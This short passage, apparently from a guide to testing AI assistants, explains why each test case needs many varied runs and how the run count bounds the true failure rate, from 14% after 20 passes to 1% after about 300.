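Each case needs many runs, preferably with different wordings, because a model can pass once by luck. If an assistant passes a case 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, 20 passes in a row would happen one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. That many runs may be excessive for the Christmas question, but they are justified for any case in which a mistake sends an email.
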